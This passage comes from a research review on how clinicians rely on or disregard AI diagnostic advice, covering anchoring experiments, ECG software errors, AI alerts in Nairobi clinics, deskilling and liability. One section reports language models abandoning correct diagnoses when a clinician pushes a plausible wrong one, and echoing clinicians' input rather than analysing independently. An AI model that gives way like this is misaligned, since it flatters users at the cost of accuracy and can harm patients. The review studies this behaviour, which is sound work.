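Some of the pathologists' changes may have had nothing to do with the AI. An expert who says 27% one week could easily say 23% two weeks later, and nobody did the second round without AI, so we can't tell how often this happened. A study of ear diseases suggests that it can happen a lot. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians changed 46 correct diagnoses to wrong ones after seeing the AI's. In 33 of the 46, the AI had given the same correct diagnosis, so they can't have been following it. Rosbach and colleagues counted only cases where the AI was wrong, which rules out changes like those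 33, but an expert could still drift to the wrong side of 25% by chance in the cases they counted.

### Anchoring or sensible updating

To measure the pull of the AI's number, Rosbach and colleagues fitted a regression that predicts each expert's estimate with AI from the two earlier numbers:

estimate with AI = constant + 0.55 × (estimate alone) + 0.44 × (AI's estimate)

If the constant is left out, an expert whose own estimate was 20% and who then saw an AI estimate of 40% would settle on about 29%. With the countdown running, the AI's weight rose from 0.41 to 0.48 and the weight of the expert's own estimate fell from 0.57 to 0.50. The researchers concluded that the experts anchored on the AI, and more so when they were short of time.

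Negative consultations were no more common under time pressure, with 19 with the countdown and 19 without. The estimates in those cases were an average of 28 points from the truth under time pressure and 19 points without it, but with so few cases and such a wide spread, the difference could be due to chance.

A weight of 0.44 does not in itself show anchoring. In Tversky and Kahneman's experiment, the number on the wheel had nothing to do with African countries, so any pull towards it was an error. An AI's count of tumour cells is evidence about the tumour, and an expert who ignored it would usually do worse. Rosbach and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that people should move about halfway towards good independent advice, although they typically move about 30% of the way. The experts' 0.44 is above the typical figure and slightly below the recommended one, so one could call it anchoring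 on the AI or on their own first estimate.

One way to distinguish anchoring from updating is to check whether experts give bad advice less weight. They did, giving the AI's estimate a weight of 0.74 when it was closer to the truth than their own and 0.30 when their own was closer. Rosbach and colleagues treat the 0.30 as anchoring, because the experts could not fully disregard poor advice. But the experts didn't know which estimates were poor, and a sensible person who can only partly tell good advice from bad will give some weight to both.

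All these weights probably exaggerate the AI's influence. Even if the experts had ignored the AI and simply looked at each image again, their new estimate and the AI's would both be attempts at the same true percentage. Where an expert's first estimate had been much too low, the other two would usually both be higher, and this would appear in the regression as a pull towards the AI. The same effect would make the AI's weight look larger whenever its estimate was the more accurate one. It could also explain part of the effect of time pressure, since a rushed first estimate is less reliable. A group that repeated the task without AI would show how much of the 0.44 to subtract.

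The other way to identify anchoring is to vary whether the clinician or the AI answers first. Rosbach and colleagues' experts all worked alone first, so their study can't identify anchoring this way.

### Whether it matters who answers first

Few studies of clinicians have tested the effect of order. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies published up to May 2025 and found only one that did.

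In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) have since tested 70 American physicians, almost all in internal medicine. The physicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. Some saw the AI's diagnoses and suggested next steps before giving their own. The others answered first, using ordinary reference sources, then gave their answers to the AI, read its response and decided whether to revise. Graders marked the answers without knowing which group each physician was in.

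| | Physicians | Cases | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician's first answer, without AI | 43 | 146 | 75% |
| Physician first, then AI | 43 | 146 | 82% |
| AI first, then physician | 27 | 108 | 85% |
| AI alone | None | 30 | 87% |

The first two rows are the same physicians before and after they saw the AI's answer.

If physicians anchor on the first answer they see, those who see the AI's answer first should stay closer to it. Since the AI scored higher than physicians did alone, the physicians who see it first should also score higher than those who start from their own answer. They did, but only by 3.0 points, and the 95% confidence interval ran from 1.7 points worse to 7.6 points better. The trial had enough participants to detect a difference of 10 points, so it could easily have missed a smaller one. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the part of the score that would most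 affect a patient, physicians who saw the AI's answer first scored 8.9 points higher (interval 1.1 to 16).

This is weak support for anchoring, because the order also changed the advice. When physicians went first, the AI received their answers before writing its own. It was instructed to analyse the case independently, but it often repeated what the physicians had said. Those physicians may have gained less because the second opinion was less independent, even if they did not anchor. They also automatically saw a table comparing their reasoning with the AI's, while the other group could choose whether to see it.

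The trial also can't show whether wrong advice does more harm when it comes first, because the researchers planted no errors and the AI was usually right. When physicians answered first and then saw its advice, their score for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12.

The best recent test using wrong AI advice comes from outside medicine. Yan (2026), in *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, randomised 240 trainee teachers at a Chinese university and analysed the results of 218. For each of 12 classroom scenarios, participants chose a teaching plan and a reason for it. In one scenario, a student rarely speaks in class but takes notes, finishes the work and participates in other ways. The misleading AI advice was to treat the silence as a lack of engagement and call on students at random. An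 expert panel had chosen the correct answers, and participants had to get both the plan and the reason right to be scored as correct.

One group answered before seeing the AI's recommendation and could then revise its answers. A second group saw the recommendation with the scenario. For both groups, six recommendations were right and six were misleading.

| | Answered before seeing the AI | Saw the AI first |
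|---|---|---|
| Correct with right advice | 65.2% | 66.2% |
| Correct with misleading advice | 53.5% | 37.3% |
| Copied the misleading advice completely | 25.8% | 46.8% |

When the AI's advice was misleading, the trainees who saw it before answering did worse than a third group who had no AI. Those who answered before seeing the advice did about as well as the group without AI.

Anchoring explains why people who saw a wrong answer first were more likely to keep it. It also predicts that trainees who answered first would keep their own mistakes when the AI was right, but the two groups were almost equally accurate when the advice was right. However, the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a loss of roughly ten points from this effect. Another explanation is that answering first made the trainees read the scenario properly. If so, the remedy worked by preventing premature closure, and anchoring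 had little to do with it. Yan did not measure how the trainees reached their answers, so either explanation is possible.

The two groups' tasks also differed in more than order. Trainees who saw the AI's advice before answering were then prompted to reread the scenario and revise their answer if they wished. The others gave their final answer straight after seeing the advice. All the trainees saw the scenarios in the same sequence. Trainee teachers may also be easier to mislead than experienced physicians, who have stronger first opinions.

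Yan's results and those of Everett and colleagues are compatible. In both, people who saw the AI first seem to have ended up closer to it, which helped when the AI was usually right and hurt when it was wrong half the time. In Yan's study, answering first gained 16.2 points when the advice was misleading and lost 1.0 when it was right. By a rough estimate, answering first would therefore help overall if the AI were wrong more than about 6% of the time. But nobody has measured the loss precisely, and if it were really 10 points, the AI would have to be wrong more than 38% of the time.

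### When the clinician's answer steers the AI

In a sample of 58 cases from their trial, Everett and colleagues checked how often the AI's list included all three of the physician's first diagnoses. It did in 48% of cases when the AI had been given the physician's answers, and in 3% when it had not.

Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) tested this on a larger scale in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*. They gave 61 published cases to 21 versions of eight language models. Each model analysed each case first without clinician input, then again with a clinician's diagnoses and proposed next steps and an instruction to do its own analysis.

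When the models had an expert's reasoning, they shared at least three diagnoses with the expert in 93.5% of runs, up from 65.8%. They also listed the correct diagnosis 20.4 percentage points more often, though part of that gain is copying, since the expert's list contained the answer. The researchers then wrote a version that left out the correct diagnosis, as an inexperienced clinician might. With this version, the models listed the correct diagnosis an average of 5.4 percentage points less often than they had alone, but the effect varied widely between models. GPT-4o lost almost 30 points, while one version of Gemini 3 Pro lost none.

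Lopez and colleagues also had a simulated clinician argue with the models. GPT-4o always gave up a wrong diagnosis when the clinician argued for the right one, but it also gave up a right diagnosis 97% of the time when the clinician argued for a plausible wrong one. Versions of GPT-5 that reasoned before answering changed a wrong diagnosis about 27% of the time and a right one about 6%. Newer models may behave differently. Clinicians face the same trade-off, since being easy to correct often goes with being easy to mislead.

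This kind of anchoring makes dependence neglect worse. Suppose a physician's first diagnosis is right in 70 of 100 cases. An AI that has not seen the diagnosis agrees in 60 of those 70 cases and in 3 of the 30 where the physician is wrong. When the two agree, the physician is right in 60 of 63 cases, or 95%. Now suppose the AI reads the physician's diagnosis first, and agrees in 68 of the 70 cases and 18 of the 30. When the two agree, the physician is now right in 68 of 86 cases, or 79%. A physician who treats the AI's agreement as an independent second opinion will be much too sure of the diagnosis.

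With misleading input, GPT-5's rate of listing the correct diagnosis fell from 75.5% to 65.1%. Adding a sentence in which the clinician admitted a lack of confidence eliminated the drop. Overconfidence could therefore cause errors in a way that the original list of biases did not anticipate, because the AI may agree with a clinician who sounds certain instead of correcting them.

For models that agree too readily, Lopez and colleagues recommend getting the AI's analysis before telling it what the clinician thinks. This is compatible with Yan's finding that people should answer first, because a clinician can write down a diagnosis before looking at the AI's and not show it to the AI until both have answered.

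### Confidence in one's own reading

People who are sure of their first answer rely less on AI. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), an experiment with reasoning puzzles, participants adopted the AI's answer 81.8% of the time when they were least confident and 35.9% when they were most confident. The relationship was much weaker among the pathology experts. Rosbach and colleagues scored reliance from 0 (the expert kept their own estimate) to 1 (the expert adopted the AI's), and each extra point of confidence on a five-point scale lowered the score by only 0.03, a borderline significant result.

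The puzzle result appears to conflict with Kovach and colleagues' study of faces, where the participants who had been surest changed their estimates the most when the AI contradicted them. But whether confident people look stubborn depends on the measure. Someone who raises their estimate of the probability that a person is 21 or older from 2.5% to 32% still thinks the person is probably under 21. This would count as ignoring the AI in a study of changed answers, but as a large effect in a study of changes in probability.

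Confidence is also not the same as overconfidence, which researchers can measure only by comparing confidence with accuracy. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* uses a simple index for this:

overconfidence = average confidence − average accuracy

Someone who is 80% confident on average and right 60% of the time has an overconfidence score of 0.2. To test whether overconfidence causes under-reliance, researchers would need to measure each clinician's score before showing them any AI advice.

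Küper and colleagues came closest to such a test. Their dermatologists moved a slider from 0 (definitely benign) to 100 (definitely malignant), and the researchers treated a position within 20 points of either end as confident. The more confident dermatologists were also more accurate. They gave the AI's advice less weight and were better at keeping a right answer when the AI was wrong. Confidence had no significant relationship with whether they accepted correct advice after making a mistake, although overconfidence should have made them more likely to reject it.

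That seems to count against the prediction, but the study had little chance of confirming it. The dermatologists corrected only 10% of their own mistakes when the AI was right, so they accepted too little good advice for confidence to reduce it much. The scoring also helped to create the link between confidence and accuracy, because the researchers counted any answer between 41 and 60 as wrong whatever the lesion was, and all of those answers were unconfident. A slider position is also only a rough substitute for asking people how sure they are, because a dermatologist can be certain that a lesion is borderline.

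Other researchers have collected the data needed to test whether overconfident clinicians reject the most good advice, but have not reported that test. Liu and Wu (2026), in *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, had 96 physicians rate their confidence before seeing the AI's diagnosis, but compared confidence with accuracy only for the final answers. The claim therefore remains plausible but largely untested in the recent experiments.

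### Confidence after seeing the AI's answer

Higher confidence during AI-assisted work is associated with more reliance on the AI. Among the pathology experts, each extra point of confidence in their AI-assisted estimates was associated with a reliance score 0.08 higher. Their average confidence also rose from 3.30 to 3.64 once they had the AI.

This doesn't contradict the finding about confidence in one's own reading, because the expert gave the second rating after seeing the AI's number. An expert who has just moved to the AI's estimate may feel surer because the two now agree. The confidence could be a result of relying on the AI, a cause of it, or both. It is a poor predictor of reliance because nobody can measure it until the clinician has already decided what to do with the advice.

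AI can raise clinicians' confidence without changing their answers. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, residents changed their confidence, mostly upwards, in 19.2% of readings after seeing the AI's output, but changed the BI-RADS category in only 9.7%. Nobody reread the mammograms without AI, so some of the increase may come from looking twice.

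The extra confidence is useful only if it rises and falls with accuracy, and it often doesn't. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians were right 62.5% of the time when the AI suggested the correct diagnosis and 40.0% when it did not. They tended to be more confident with the AI switched on, although the difference narrowly missed statistical significance, and their confidence did not depend on whether the AI was right. *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025) found that receiving advice made people outside medicine more confident in both themselves and the AI.

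Yan's trainees show how this can produce overconfidence without making anyone feel especially sure. With misleading advice, average confidence exceeded accuracy by 0.32 in those who saw the AI first and by 0.17 in those who answered first. Yet the two groups were almost equally confident when they were wrong, at 65% and 63%. The first group was more overconfident mainly because its members accepted the AI's mistakes and so were wrong more often.

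### Experience as a predictor

People with more experience usually rely less on AI, though not always. Ten studies in Jackson and colleagues' review examined this. Five found that experts followed AI advice less often than non-experts, and the other five found no clear relationship. Rosbach and colleagues divided their experts into four bands, from under 5 years of experience to over 15. The reliance score fell by 0.06 with each step up, a difference of 0.18 between the bottom and top bands. Only two of the 28 experts were in the bottom band, so the estimate is weak evidence about beginners.

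Relying less on AI advice is an advantage only if clinicians reject the advice that is wrong. In the study of ear diseases, professors accepted 65.8% of the AI's diagnoses that differed from their own, compared with 84.0% for senior residents and 79.7% for junior residents. But the AI was very accurate, and when the professors rejected its diagnosis, their final answer was right in only 11 of 26 cases.

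The dermatologists' results were also mixed. The more experienced ones trusted and relied on the AI less, which made them better at keeping right answers when the AI was wrong but worse at correcting their own mistakes when it was right. They were also more confident, although years of experience were not significantly related to accuracy. Experience may have made them overconfident, or the task may have been a poor test of what they had learned, since they saw only a picture and not the patient.

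In *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, by contrast, the most experienced clinicians were the most confident and the most accurate. In Dratsch and colleagues' study, very experienced radiologists also resisted wrong suggestions much better than their juniors, without losing accuracy when the suggestions were right. So experience can bring better judgement about when to follow an AI, or only a greater reluctance to follow it. To predict which, researchers need to know how accurate the experienced clinicians are at the task, and years in practice are a poor guide to that.

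## What records, surveys and interviews show about systems in use

Researchers who plant errors in an experiment know which advice is wrong, but they don't learn what clinicians do on an ordinary working day, when most advice is right and the patients are real. Medical records, clinic audits and interviews give a closer view of that work, though they usually lack comparison groups to show what clinicians would have done without the software.

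### Computer readings of electrocardiograms

For more than thirty years, clinicians have used software to read electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity. Most modern ECG machines suggest a diagnosis, and a physician is supposed to check it. One common suggestion is atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm that raises the risk of stroke. Physicians often treat it with anticoagulants, which prevent clots but can cause serious bleeding, so a false diagnosis can harm the patient.

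Bogun, Anh and colleagues (2004), in *Misdiagnosis of atrial fibrillation and its clinical consequences*, reread 2,298 ECGs that a computer had labelled as atrial fibrillation. The computer was wrong on 442 (19%), which came from 382 patients. For 92 of these patients (24%), the physician who had ordered the ECG did not correct the mistake. Nearly all of the 92 had unnecessary tests, and 39 received inappropriate treatment, such as anticoagulants or drugs to control the rhythm. The mistake also led to a final diagnosis of intermittent atrial fibrillation in 43 patients.

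Physicians therefore caught about three-quarters of the false alarms. The study can't show how many cases of atrial fibrillation they missed because the computer had missed them, since the researchers collected only ECGs that it had flagged. *The most common errors in automatic ECG interpretation* (2025) reports 28 ECGs on which software missed a different abnormality, a disturbance in how the electrical signal travels through the heart. The paper also mentions a proposal that physicians should read only the ECGs the software calls abnormal. This would save time, but no physician would check the ECGs it had wrongly called normal.

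In a newer study, the software was more accurate, but physicians corrected its errors less often. Lindow, Kron and colleagues (2019), in *Erroneous computer-based interpretations of atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter*, examined six months of ECGs from 31 primary care centres in southern Sweden. The software had reported atrial fibrillation, or the related rhythm atrial flutter, in 988 patients, and was wrong in 89. Records included the physician's own interpretation for 77 of the 89, and in 36 of those the physician had accepted the wrong reading. Twelve patients started anticoagulants because of a misdiagnosis. None had a recorded major bleed, and five later received a correct diagnosis.

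Lindow and colleagues compare their results with Bogun and colleagues' and with those of a hospital study by Hwan Bae and others.

| Study | Setting | Computer readings that were wrong | Wrong readings that physicians corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bogun and colleagues | Hospital | 19% | 76% |
| Hwan Bae and others | Hospital | 9% | 85% |
| Lindow and colleagues | Primary care | 9% | 53% |

The two studies with a 9% error rate had different rates of correction, whereas similar rates would be expected if physicians simply checked less as software improved. Lindow and colleagues point out that primary care physicians need very broad knowledge and can't be expected to read ECGs as well as specialists. In nine of the Swedish cases, the physician asked a cardiologist, who corrected the diagnosis every time. This fits Norman's view that errors come from missing knowledge, although nine cases are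 very few and the studies used different software.

Some physicians would also have made mistakes without the computer. Lindow and colleagues describe a randomised experiment by Tsai and others, in which internal medicine residents read ECGs with and without a computer's interpretation. On the ECGs that the computer got wrong, the residents were right 57% of the time alone and 48% of the time with its interpretation. The wrong interpretation lowered their accuracy by nine percentage points, but they misread 43% of these ECGs even without it. Many of the 36 uncorrected readings in Sweden may have been of difficult ECGs that the physician would have misread alone.

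In the Swedish data, the software was wrong on 7% of its readings of atrial fibrillation but 34% of its readings of atrial flutter. A physician who knew this would have checked the flutter readings much more carefully. Lindow and colleagues do not report separate correction rates for the two, so we can't tell whether physicians adjusted to the difference in reliability.

### Red alerts in Nairobi

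The best evidence on ignored advice comes from Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Nairobi, Kenya. Clinical officers, who have three years of training and a year's internship, see most of the patients. In 2025, Penda gave some of these officers AI Consult, a tool built on the language model GPT-4o that reads the notes as the clinician types. It shows a green mark if it finds no problem, a yellow one for a moderate concern and a red alert for a serious one. The clinician has to acknowledge a red alert before continuing but doesn't have to follow its advice.

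*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared nearly 40,000 visits to clinicians with and without AI Consult. Penda had assigned the clinicians at random within each clinic. Physicians who did not know which group a visit came from judged a sample of 5,666 visits from the notes. The clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors, or one fewer visit with a diagnostic error for every 18 visits, and 13% fewer treatment errors. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study, and some of its staff were co-authors.

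The tool also ran in the background for clinicians who could not see its alerts, so the researchers knew which alerts they would have seen. At first, 35–40% of visits in both groups ended with a red alert unresolved. The tool reduced treatment errors by only 4% in the first month, which could have been chance. Penda then coached clinicians, appointed a respected colleague in each clinic to promote the tool, and told clinicians how their rate of unresolved alerts compared with their colleagues'. The share of visits ending with an unresolved red alert fell to 20% among clinicians who could see the alerts and stayed at about 40% among the others.

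Clinicians with the tool also began to trigger fewer alerts. The share of their visits in which the first check came up red fell from 45% to 35%, so they were probably learning to avoid some mistakes before the software flagged them. But the clinicians who left the most alerts unresolved improved at first and then slipped back towards the end, and Korom and colleagues suspect that they had stopped engaging with the tool.

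Overconfidence could explain some of the ignored alerts, since many clinicians were surprised by their rankings and the group improved after seeing them. But Penda made several other changes at about the same time, including speeding up the software, which had been so slow that advice often came too late. Some clinicians had also been writing their notes after the patient had left to collect medicine. Even when an alert came in time, a clinician who had already explained the plan to the patient could find it awkward to change it.

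Clinicians may also ignore alerts about unnecessary antibiotics because their patients want the drugs. Patients who received an inappropriate medicine were less likely to seek care elsewhere afterwards than those who received only appropriate ones (8% against 12%). Regret could also lead clinicians to ignore these alerts, because a clinician who dreads leaving an infection untreated will want to prescribe the antibiotic. In the experiments on scans, regret should make clinicians follow alarms, but here following the alert means doing less.

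Leaving an alert unresolved is also not always a mistake. The reviewing physicians found a diagnostic error in 46% of visits that ended with a red alert about the diagnosis, compared with 21% of those that ended with a green mark. The alerts were therefore informative, but in more than half of the visits with an unresolved red alert about the diagnosis, the reviewers found no serious fault with it. Counting every unresolved alert as under-reliance would greatly exaggerate how common under-reliance is.

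Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, dealt with this by having experts judge the alerts. In their randomised trial of the same tool at Penda, with 103 clinical officers and more than 9,000 patients, experts reviewed 1,000 of the red alerts and judged 92% of them to be mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed 19.5% of the alerts fully and 57.3% partly, and rejected 23.2%. The experts thought the clinician's response was unjustified in 71.6% of cases. Alerts that were rejected or fully followed made up only 42.7% of the total, so the experts must also have faulted at least half of the responses in which clinicians followed the advice partly.

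This is the clearest evidence of under-reliance in everyday care. A study that recorded only whether clinicians accepted or rejected the advice would have missed much of this under-reliance, because a clinician can order the test the software recommends but keep the wrong prescription.

The trial did not find a clear benefit for patients. Treatment failed within 14 days in 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but this result was also compatible with no effect. Because treatment rarely failed in either group, an improvement would have been hard to detect even if the tool was useful. The tool might also have helped more if clinicians had followed more of its advice.

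### Choosing which advice to follow

At two clinics in Kano, Nigeria, health workers followed only about a third of an AI's recommendations, and they were not good at choosing which ones to follow. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (2026), Abaluck, Pless and colleagues had 21 community health workers examine patients and write a care plan for each, then revise it after reading a language model's comments. A physician examined the same patients separately and treated them without using the health workers' plans. The physician later compared the two versions of each plan without knowing which was which.

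The model made nearly four recommendations per patient. Its recommendations on tests or prescriptions were about as likely to move the health worker's plan away from the physician's as towards it. The researchers had trained the health workers to treat the advice as potentially flawed and to adopt only what they agreed with, but the workers were only slightly more likely than chance to follow the recommendations that brought their plans closer to the physician's.

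Suppose that half of 100 recommendations are good, and a health worker follows a third of them without being able to tell good from bad. The worker will adopt about 17 bad recommendations and reject about 33 good ones. This is both over-reliance and under-reliance, and it can happen without any tendency to trust the software too much or too little. As with observer variability, the errors don't consistently go in one direction. A warning that the AI can be wrong doesn't help much if the person lacks the knowledge to see where.

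The physician's plan is an imperfect standard, because physicians disagree and can be wrong, but laboratory tests for malaria, urinary tract infection and anaemia gave similar results. The advice led the health workers to drop some malaria tests that turned out negative and to add negative tests for the other two conditions. The number of cases they would have found did not increase significantly.

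People's satisfaction with advice is a poor guide to whether they use it well. The health workers overwhelmingly said that the feedback was helpful. In Nairobi, all 36 clinicians who answered a question about AI Consult said it had improved their care, although 21 others who had the tool did not take part in the survey.

### Detection after routine use

Clinicians who use AI every day may also become worse at working without it. In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI before and after four Polish centres introduced AI to point out polyps. Experienced endoscopists found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of these patients in the three months before the introduction and 22.4% in the three months after.

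The fall of six percentage points could have other causes. The patients who had a colonoscopy without AI may have differed between the two periods, and the centres did many more colonoscopies in the second period. Still, a fall of this size is worrying because the endoscopists were experienced and the change happened within months.

Lists of reasoning biases would not have predicted this result, because anchoring, overconfidence and base-rate neglect are errors in how people use the information they have. An endoscopist who no longer notices a flat polyp has less information to use, but may reason well about everything they do see. The endoscopists also had no AI advice to follow or reject in these colonoscopies. The remedy is different too, because learning about biases can't restore an endoscopist's skill at spotting polyps.

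Loss of skill can also make an AI look better than it is. Suppose endoscopists find adenomas in 28% of patients without AI and 30% with it, a gain of two percentage points. If their unaided rate falls to 22% and their rate with AI stays at 30%, the apparent gain grows to eight points, though patients are no better off. Studies of reliance have the same weakness because they use the clinician's unaided answer as the baseline.

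Khumalo and Alaqra (2026), in *Perceptions of Health Care Professionals on the Integration and Use of AI*, interviewed 18 health professionals in cancer care and one expert in medical AI. Some participants described colleagues who began as sceptics and later felt uneasy if the AI had not also reviewed an examination. Others feared that younger clinicians would not get enough practice to trust their own judgement. They suggested requiring clinicians to do some work without AI, such as outlining organs on scans by hand.

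A few participants had seen automation bias in colleagues. One said that when the AI marks something, some reviewers "just buy the AI's decision". The interviews suggest that some clinicians do this because they trust the AI more than themselves, and others because it is easier to click and move on than to check. Better training is more likely to help the first group than the second, but an experiment that counts only final answers can't distinguish between them.

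Participants also described under-reliance, saying that some clinicians resist effective software because they want the right answer to come from their own knowledge. Resentment about how managers introduced the software, which is not on the list of biases, can also play a part. In one case, radiologists were still unhappy with a tool that other institutions had accepted, because nobody had told them about it early enough.

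Nineteen interviews can't show how common any of this is. The researchers also chose people familiar with AI, and interviewees may find it easier to describe automation bias in their colleagues than in themselves.

### Blame for overruling the AI

Most of the cancer professionals who discussed responsibility thought it lay with the clinician. One said that if a patient receives a wrong interpretation, "it's always on the radiologist, not on the AI". A radiologist who believes this has a reason to think about how disagreeing with the software will look later.

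In 2025, Bernstein and colleagues gave mock jurors a description of a lawsuit against a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a lung cancer, and varied what an AI had said about the same scan. Half of the jurors sided with the patient when the AI had also missed the bleed, compared with 73% when the AI had found it. For the cancer, the figures were 64% and 79%. Telling jurors how often the AI made mistakes tended to make them more lenient toward the radiologist.

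The radiologist made the same mistake each time, so the AI's opinion changed only how blameworthy the mistake seemed. A radiologist who wants to avoid blame should therefore be reluctant to dismiss an AI's alarm, even a doubtful one. This is close to what Feinstein's chagrin factor predicts. This reluctance also helps explain why, in the pilot study on chest X-rays, wrong AI results misled radiologists less when they thought the hospital would delete those results.

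The jurors' verdicts show that such a fear would be reasonable, but not that radiologists act on it. Unlike the jurors in the study, real jurors hear expert witnesses and deliberate together. The lawsuits also concerned only missed disease, not needless biopsies ordered because of a false alarm, so the study can't show whether following the AI protects a radiologist who turns out to be wrong.

### Agreement with the software over time

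Records often show only whether the clinician changed what the software wrote. In *Factors associated with physician modifications to automated ECG interpretations*, Chiu, Sahashi and colleagues (2025) compared 159,630 computer-generated ECG reports from a Los Angeles hospital with the versions that physicians finalised. Physicians changed 31.3% of the computer-generated reports. The rate fell from 42.2% in 2011–12 to 18.4% in 2023, with rises and falls in between.

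Chiu and colleagues think improvements in the software may explain the decline. That is plausible, but the physicians may instead have been checking less, which could also explain the falling rejection rate among the radiologists in Goldsmith-Pinkham's study. Chiu and colleagues had no reference standard for telling these explanations apart, whereas Bogun's and Lindow's teams had the ECGs reread.

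The measure also counts any difference in wording as a change, so a physician who only tidied up a sentence appears to have disagreed with the computer. Physicians with less than 15 years' experience changed 25% of reports, those with 16–23 years changed 42%, and those with more than 36 years changed 28%. These differences are just as hard to interpret, because the middle group may have been the most careful, been the fussiest, or read the most difficult ECGs.

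### Who decides what the right answer was

Adding a reference standard solves this problem only if the standard is independent of the AI. In Bogun and colleagues' study, 43 patients had a final diagnosis that came from the computer's mistake. If the researchers had taken the diagnosis in the medical record as the truth, they would have scored the computer as right in all 43 cases, and a physician who disagreed with it as wrong. This error is called incorporation bias, a concept that grew out of Ransohoff and Feinstein's concerns about diagnostic tests.

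Reviewers who judge care from written notes may favour AI for a similar reason. A language model is good at making a note more complete, and a reviewer can't see what the clinician failed to ask or write down. In Nigeria, academic physicians who read the notes preferred the plans revised with AI, while the physicians who had examined the patients saw little or no improvement. In the trial at Penda, experts also rated the diagnoses and treatment plans in the AI group's notes as better, but patients did not clearly benefit. Researchers seldom measure what happens to patients, and only 4 of the 26 studies of treatment decisions in the review by Strong and colleagues did.

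Korom and colleagues also had two of OpenAI's own models grade the notes. The physician reviewers found 13% fewer treatment errors in the AI group, but the models found 22% and 19% fewer. The researchers acknowledge that clinicians may have learned to write notes that suit a language model, which another language model would then grade more favourably than a physician would. However, the models agreed with the physicians slightly more often than the physicians agreed with each other, and one model found almost the same reduction in diagnostic errors as the physicians did.

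An AI can have an advantage even if people made the reference standard without its help. *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély, 2026) is a crossover study in which 51 Hungarian high-school students looked for arthritis in 50 knee X-rays, once with an AI and once without, at least 28 days apart. The AI had learned from the labels of a public collection of X-rays, and the researchers chose the images so that the AI would be right on 35 of the 50 according to those labels. They scored the students' answers against the same labels and against the judgement of a radiologist and two radiology residents, who did not know the original labels or the AI's answers.

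| Reference standard | Images scored | Correct without AI | Correct with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original labels | 50 | 60.4% | 65.3% |
| New panel | 27 | 78.4% | 80.8% |

The AI's benefit was statistically significant under the original labels, but not in the main analysis using the panel's labels. That analysis left out 23 images that the panel had judged to be borderline. Most of the apparent benefit had come from these images, where the AI moved students towards the original label although the panel could not say whether the knee had arthritis. The benefit was also not significant when the researchers included the borderline images and counted them either as healthy or as arthritic.

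It is unclear whether the new panel's grades were more accurate than the original labels. Its members agreed poorly on the five-point arthritis scale before they discussed the images (kappa 0.18), and they tended to give higher grades than the original labels. Baltay and colleagues therefore claim only that the result depends on which experts one believes. The participants were students with no medical training, so the size of the effect may differ for clinicians, but the scoring problem would arise with any group of readers.

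How the borderline images are handled affects even the most basic prediction about reliance, which is the direction of the error. When the researchers left those images out, every case of over-reliance involved a student accepting the AI's failure to detect arthritis. When they counted the images as healthy, 247 of the 354 cases involved a student accepting a false alarm, although the students' answers were the same. Feinstein had found the same problem in the nurses' estimates of fever, where the accuracy of touch depended on what one did with the children in the middle category.

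## Designing oversight around known errors

Hospitals usually leave the final decision to a clinician and count on that person to catch the software's mistakes. AHRQ, the US government agency that studies the quality of health care, points out that this works only if people review AI output effectively and consistently, which they don't always do. If the old errors of judgement help explain why reviewers fail, each error should suggest a safeguard. Researchers can then test whether the safeguard reduces over-reliance without causing as much under-reliance.

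### Showing what an alarm means in this clinic

To counter base-rate neglect, the software can calculate and display the chance that a flagged woman has cancer, as Branch and colleagues proposed. If it flags 90% of women who have breast cancer and 10% of women who don't, it would display 4% in a screening programme where 0.5% of women have cancer, and 69% in a clinic for women with lumps where 20% have it.

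The figure has to come from the hospital's own patients. If the screening programme used the clinic's 69%, its radiologists would take alarms far too seriously, however well they reasoned.

A low figure could cause the opposite error. A radiologist who reads "4%" next to a marked image may dismiss the mark, although cancer is almost nine times as likely as it was before the mark and even a 4% chance can justify a biopsy. It would help to show the clinic's chosen threshold for action next to the chance of cancer.

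The evidence for this safeguard is indirect and mixed. Physicians in the follow-up to Qazi and colleagues' trial did better when they saw how far to trust each recommendation, but radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' study did not benefit on average from seeing a probability. A direct test would show radiologists the same marked images with either the error rates or the chance of cancer, and would vary the base rate. If showing the chance of cancer works, the radiologists who see it should respond more to the base rate without missing more cancers.

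### Thinking before the AI answers

In 2003 Croskerry proposed "cognitive forcing strategies", rules that physicians apply to themselves to prevent errors such as premature closure. For example, a physician who finds one fracture on an X-ray should look for a second before stopping. The physician has to remember the rule at the right moment, which physicians may not reliably do. In a 2014 controlled trial by Sherbino and colleagues, medical students who were taught such strategies did no better than those who were not.

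Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) built the rule into the software instead. In their online experiment, 199 people chose ingredients to make meals lower in carbohydrates, with suggestions from an AI that was sometimes wrong. Some participants saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to decide first, wait, or click to ask for the suggestion. These steps reduced over-reliance more than explanations alone did, but they mainly helped people who enjoy thinking hard, and participants disliked the designs that helped most.

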